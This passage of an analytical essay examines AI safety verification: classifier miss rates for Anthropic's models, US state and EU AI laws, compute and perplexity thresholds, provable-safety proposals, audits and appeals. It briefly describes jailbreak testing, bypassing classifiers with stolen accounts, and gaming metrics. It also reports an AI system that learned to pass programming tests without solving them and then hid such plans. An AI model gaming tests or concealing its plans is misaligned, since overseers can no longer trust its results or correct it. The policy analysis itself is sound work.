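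Anthropic aims to decide within seven business days, which is too slow for a company that is already under attack. Verification also lets an attacker get past the classifiers by stealing a verified user's account. This is presumably why Anthropic has given Defense members until December 15, 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login methods.

Biologists had to wait longer. At launch, Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks, but in August it was still limiting most biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

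OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and planned work, and it still blocks help with weapons. It admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. A small laboratory without a service agreement may do equally harmless work but have no way to show it.

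### The missing miss rate

Anthropic has not published an overall miss rate for Fable 5's classifiers, either at launch or after any of the changes. It has published only partial results.

| Date | Published result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour) in over 1,000 hours | How often narrower bypasses work |
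| June 9 | In one partner's test, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, even with 30 public bypass techniques | Long conversations and new techniques |
| June 30 | The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Every other technique |
| August 7 | The new biology classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use requests | The actual share |

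Even the first of these results had an exception, because the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the cybersecurity safeguards before and after the June change. Anthropic reports that the researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong, but gives no figures from their tests.

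The August update shows why a miss rate would be useful. Suppose the old biology classifier blocked 900 of 1,000 harmless test requests and the new one blocks 135, a reduction of 85%. If the old one missed one dangerous request in 100, the new one might still miss one, or it might miss five. Ordinary users would not notice the difference between those miss rates. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that makes finer distinctions, which could reduce false alarms without adding misses. But its diagram also shows the boundary moving closer to dangerous requests, which by itself would add misses.

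Misses are hard to count in real use, since a successful attacker won't report one and may have disguised the request as ordinary research. Anthropic's 30-day records should help it find some of them later. An independent tester could compare versions of the classifier more reliably by running the same secret set of dangerous requests on each and publishing only the share that got through. That figure would tell attackers very little about how to get past the classifier.

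## What a legal duty to verify AI would do

Anthropic chose Fable 5's safeguards itself, so it could narrow them two months later when they proved too strict. It would have less freedom to narrow them if a law required the check. As of December 2026, none of the main laws on advanced AI requires a formal proof of safety. They require published plans, risk assessments, tests, incident reports and, in one state, audits.

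| Law | When it applies | What it requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, file disclosures, report incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same as in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
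| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Originally from August 2026 | Assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. For most high-risk uses, the provider can do the assessment itself.

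The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks, meaning those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the first version of New York's law imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that later amendments brought it into line with California's.

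California doesn't say how safe a model must be. The developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and according to a State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

Illinois adds an outside check by requiring each large developer to hire an auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows the law and its own framework, not whether its model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework can pass.

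Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first failure to follow their own framework and up to $3 million for later ones, which gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose each promised procedure has a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year. A developer that promises five procedures has about a 5% chance of at least one lapse, while one that promises 20 has about an 18% chance. The effect is probably small for now, since these fines are minor for such large companies.

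None of the state laws makes a developer wait for a regulator to judge a model safe before releasing it. A mistaken audit finding could embarrass a developer or lead to a fine, but the developer wouldn't lose the whole value of approval (V in the approval model). A duty to prove safety before release would put all of V at risk.

### Compute as a trigger

The EU uses a conservative check to decide which general-purpose models face its strictest rules. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, the provider can argue that its model is an exception that doesn't pose systemic risks, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also add a model that is below the threshold.

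A false alarm in this case is a model that took a lot of computing power but can't do anything especially dangerous. Providers can appeal a false alarm by rebutting the presumption, and the Commission can add models that the presumption misses. False alarms are also a fairly small burden, since they lead to extra testing and reporting and not to a ban.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The second model may be only slightly more capable, so a developer who wants to avoid the rules could stop training early.

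A compute threshold is conservative only as long as dangerous abilities require a lot of compute. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train. If the states count operations the same way, their definition of a frontier model leaves those models out. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high, which suggests outsiders can't easily tell which models the laws cover.

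California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first criterion but apparently not on the second.

### The dispute over perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

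If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Lower values mean better predictions, so a company would need to show safeguards before its models' perplexity fell below an agreed value.

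Kaplan replied four days later with Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks instead of from predicting text.

A developer could game verification by adding a final step that averages the model's probabilities with equal probabilities for all 100,000 words in its vocabulary. If the model originally gave each correct word a probability of 1/2, the correct word would now get about 1/4, and the perplexity would double from 2 to 4. But the system still ranks the words in the same order, so a user who always takes the most likely word would get exactly the same answers. An inspector with access to the whole system would notice this trick, though perhaps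 not a subtler one built into training.

The push towards reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem, because it doesn't require deception. A company close to the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. This training could also make models less safe. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes an AI system that learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

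Each company would benefit from a measure that suits the way it builds models, so the companies' opinions aren't impartial. Regulators could depend less on any one measure by requiring safeguards whenever a model exceeds either of two thresholds. If each threshold misses 20% of dangerous models and the errors are independent, the combination misses only 4%. But if each raises false alarms for 10% of harmless models, the combination raises them for 19%.

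### The case for requiring proof

Some researchers want governments to regulate powerful AI more like new drugs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose requiring developers to prove that a potentially harmful AI meets agreed safety standards before they deploy it. Suppliers of powerful hardware would have to ensure that it won't run code without such a proof. The same principle would apply to other equipment, so in a bioterrorist plot, for example, the AI that designs molecules, the machine that makes DNA and the drones that spread the virus would each not operate without a proof of safety.

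Their main argument is that proof works even against an AI much smarter than people. Such an AI might deceive a tester or bribe an official, but it can't prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is also simple, and one of the checkers they cite has only about 300 lines of code.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a proof of safety can't be safe. They start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. They reason that, because a computer has a finite number of states, something can violate any safety property that has no proof, and a powerful enough AI may find out how.

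This argument is about proofs that exist in principle, but a regulator can act only on proofs that someone has found. A device with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write out a proof that covers them one at a time. A rule that rejects every system without a known proof will therefore reject some safe systems. Tegmark and Omohundro accept considerable inconvenience and expense because they believe human survival is at stake.

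Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader plan, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

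The verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of proving that failure is impossible, and that limit can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that an AI stays safe for n steps if the world model is right, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The AI then stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, that lower limit is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, so long-running systems need extremely accurate world models.

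Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that developers will be tempted to skip expensive safety measures. A thorough set of tests costs about as much for the tenth model as for the first, whereas developers can reuse specifications and proof methods. In the approval model, this reuse lowers the cost of redesign over time and so strengthens the incentive to build safely.

### Objections to requiring proof

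The most serious difficulty is writing the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to state formally that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. *The Singapore Consensus* adds that users can split some harmful tasks into steps that are harmless on their own. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

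One solution is a conservative specification that rules out more than it needs to. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it. Such an AI might well be safe, but the requirement would reject nearly every useful assistant.

The world model can cause false alarms too. Nobody can predict exactly what people will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier check them all. Suppose a household robot hands someone a kitchen knife. The verifier has to reject the robot if the set includes stabbing a guest. Leaving stabbing out would let the verifier accept the robot, but the guarantee would no longer cover that case. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a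 world model from experience and build a simplified version for formal analysis. This could make world models more accurate, but designers would still have to choose which human behaviours to include.

Size is another obstacle, since frontier models are vastly larger than the networks in the certified-training experiments. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal largely avoids this problem because they expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover algorithms, and AI would then turn these into ordinary programs with proofs. They expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are strong at learning algorithms, not at running them. But nobody has converted a frontier language model into a program that people can verify, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need human-level ability before it can express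 all its own knowledge as code. Until such conversion is possible, a law that required proof would in effect ban frontier models.

*The Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that existing methods couldn't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The committee that planned it included Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who favor proof and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. AI models have since become much better at writing proofs, but that doesn't close the specification gap.

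Other critics doubt that proof could ever work for such systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a provably safe design would need an infeasible amount of computing power, and that a change in physics could make the proof irrelevant. The worry about computing power is reasonable for large systems, but the one about physics seems weak, since a new theory would be unlikely to change how today's chips behave.

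*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) shows that a fixed verifier can't prove that an action is both safe and highly complex, where "complex" means that no short program can produce its description. Hasan also claims that no fixed verifier can certify every safe action once the actions become complex enough. The theorem doesn't support this, because a verifier needs to prove only that the action is safe. For example, it can easily check that a car's speed is below a limit, however complicated the rest of the scene is.

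### Verifying the software around a model

Developers can already verify some of the ordinary software around a model. *The Singapore Consensus* lists AI-written code, programs that connect a model to its tools, and containment measures as candidates for formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time.

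Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay the company's bills through a small program that blocks transfers beyond a total of $1,000 a day. A developer can prove that this program enforces the limit whatever the agent does, so the size of the model doesn't matter. If the verifier wrongly rejects the program, the developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. But the agent could still send $1,000 a day to a fraudster, because the proof covers only the amount.

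Security specialists consider this kind of work important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible projects. Methods for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance, and proofs that an AI can't take specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without permission, came ninth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell audits or tools for overseeing AI agents.

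A law could therefore require proof for a short list of precise properties of the surrounding software, and tests and audits for the rest. Lawmakers would have to make clear what the certificate covers, or buyers might think someone had proved the model itself safe.

### Appeals and other kinds of evidence

A law requiring developers to pass a verifier before release would need a way to correct wrongful rejections. Appeals help only if the panel deciding them can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose approval is worth 10, and the verifier rejects half of all safe systems and accepts 10% of unsafe ones. As before, 1,000 developers have extra costs of building safely spread evenly between 0 and 10. Developers can appeal any rejection for free. A careful panel reverses 80% of wrongful rejections and 10% of correct ones, while a credulous panel reverses 80% of both.

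| | Developers who build safely | Safe systems accepted | Unsafe systems accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 400 | 200 | 60 |
| Careful panel | 710 | 639 | 55 |
| Credulous panel | 80 | 72 | 754 |

The careful panel lets through a larger share of unsafe systems than the check does alone. But many more developers build safely, so slightly fewer unsafe systems reach the market. The credulous panel gives developers almost no reason to build safely, since unsafe systems pass nearly as often as safe ones.

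The best evidence a developer could bring to an appeal is a proof of the stated property. If nobody can state the property precisely, the panel must rely on tests and arguments. Companies with large legal and technical teams will be better at presenting these, whether or not their systems are safer.

### Publishing errors and recording exceptions

A regulator could also publish how often its check rejects safe systems. Google's rule of switching off analysers that too many engineers found unhelpful suggests that such figures can improve a check. But the regulator could lower that rate by passing more systems, including unsafe ones. As with Anthropic's biology classifier, outsiders also need to know how often the check passes unsafe systems.

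For ordinary software, the regulator can measure how often a check rejects safe programs and how often it passes unsafe ones by running it on programs with and without known faults. This is much harder for frontier models, because nobody has a collection of models known to be safe. The regulator could publish how many rejections it later reversed, but this figure would leave out developers who gave up without appealing. The yearly reports that California and Illinois will publish on safety incidents may reveal some unsafe models that passed, but they don't have to include mistaken audit findings.

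Illinois requires a record of exceptions. Auditors must report material deviations from the law's requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before the governor signed it, also calls for auditors to explain the rationale for each deviation. Developers must publish the report within 30 days. MISRA's deviation records show that suppliers can manage this kind of paperwork, but NASA's waivers before the Challenger accident show that records don't help if the people in charge never see them.

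Developers could abuse the Illinois system in two ways. They can remove trade secrets and security details from the published report, and might remove embarrassing findings by claiming they fall into those categories. They also choose their own auditor. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but auditors know that a developer can replace them with someone more lenient the next year. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors at random from an approved list.

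### Changes, tiers and revisions

AI companies update their models often, so a law that required a new proof or review for every update would encourage them to delay improvements, as FIPS 140 and FDA rules have done. A regulator could instead approve a company's process for making and testing changes, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. Evidence for this approach is limited, because most AI medical devices authorised by January 2025 had no such plan.

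The main danger is that many small changes add up. If each of ten updates raises the chance of a serious failure by 5%, the total increase is 63%, although no single update looks important. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full review, not just the previous one. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but lets each large developer decide what counts as substantial and explain its method in its framework. A developer could set the threshold so high that few updates require a new report.

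Scaling strictness to the possible harm is easier to defend. Practitioners who worked on dangerous or sensitive systems told Ami and colleagues that they would accept many more false alarms than most developers do. But the state laws scale their duties partly by revenue, which is a poor measure of danger. A small company would face lighter duties than a large one with the same very capable model. If the tiers depended on danger instead, developers would have an incentive to describe their models as harmless, and a regulator afraid of blame might put too many models in the strictest tier.

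Regulators can correct an outdated threshold by revising it regularly, and FedRAMP's rules on encryption modules show that a regulator can do this quickly. California's yearly review leads only to recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, so it could probably act faster. But companies will lobby at every revision, and frequent changes make a check less predictable, so a developer might fail the check because the rules changed during training.

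### Leaving for another jurisdiction

Developers can't easily escape the state laws by moving. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. Developers could give up those users, but few would do so just to avoid reports and audits.

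A requirement to prove safety would make moving abroad much more attractive to developers. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, for an expected 0.1 disasters per year, and a strict mandate cuts each developer's risk to 0.1%. If all ten stay, the expected number falls to 0.01 per year. If four move abroad and keep their old level of risk, it falls only to 0.046. The mandate would still reduce expected disasters unless the annual risk from each of those four rose above 2.35%, perhaps because they had moved somewhere with no oversight.

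Users can leave too, as Hugging Face's staff did when they switched to an open model they could run themselves. Partly because of this problem, Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware itself to check for proofs. That would require cooperation from nearly all makers of powerful chips and a way to deal with the chips people already own.

### When heavy over-rejection is right

A check can be worth having even if most of its rejections are wrong. Let H be the harm from accepting an unsafe system, L the loss from rejecting a safe one, and p the probability that a rejected system is unsafe. Rejection does more good than harm if pH > (1 − p)L, or

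H/L > (1 − p)/p.

In the original example of 1,000 systems, the verifier rejected 190 safe systems and 50 unsafe ones. Its rejections were worthwhile if an unsafe system did more than 3.8 times as much harm as the loss of a safe one. After developers improved and 95% of rejections were false alarms, the ratio had to exceed 19.8. A disaster that killed millions of people would easily meet this condition, but a model that sometimes gave bad travel advice would not.

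L can also be very large. Blocking a safe frontier model might delay new medicines or cost its users billions of dollars. Preventing $1 billion in harm, the state laws' threshold for catastrophic risk, therefore wouldn't always justify a check that was usually wrong.

This calculation leaves out how developers respond. A verifier that rejects many safe systems works best when its check is sound for a property close to the safety that people care about, so that nobody gains by submitting an unsafe system. It also helps if developers can correct false alarms with little effort and can't easily leave.

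Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that make DNA but provably can't make certain pathogens, an example that comes close to meeting these conditions. Suppose such a machine holds back every order it can't prove harmless, and a specialist reviews each held order for $500. If releasing a dangerous order would do $1 billion of harm, the review is worthwhile as long as at least one held order in two million is dangerous. But nearly every manufacturer would have to build in this safeguard, because someone who wants to make a pathogen needs only one machine without it.
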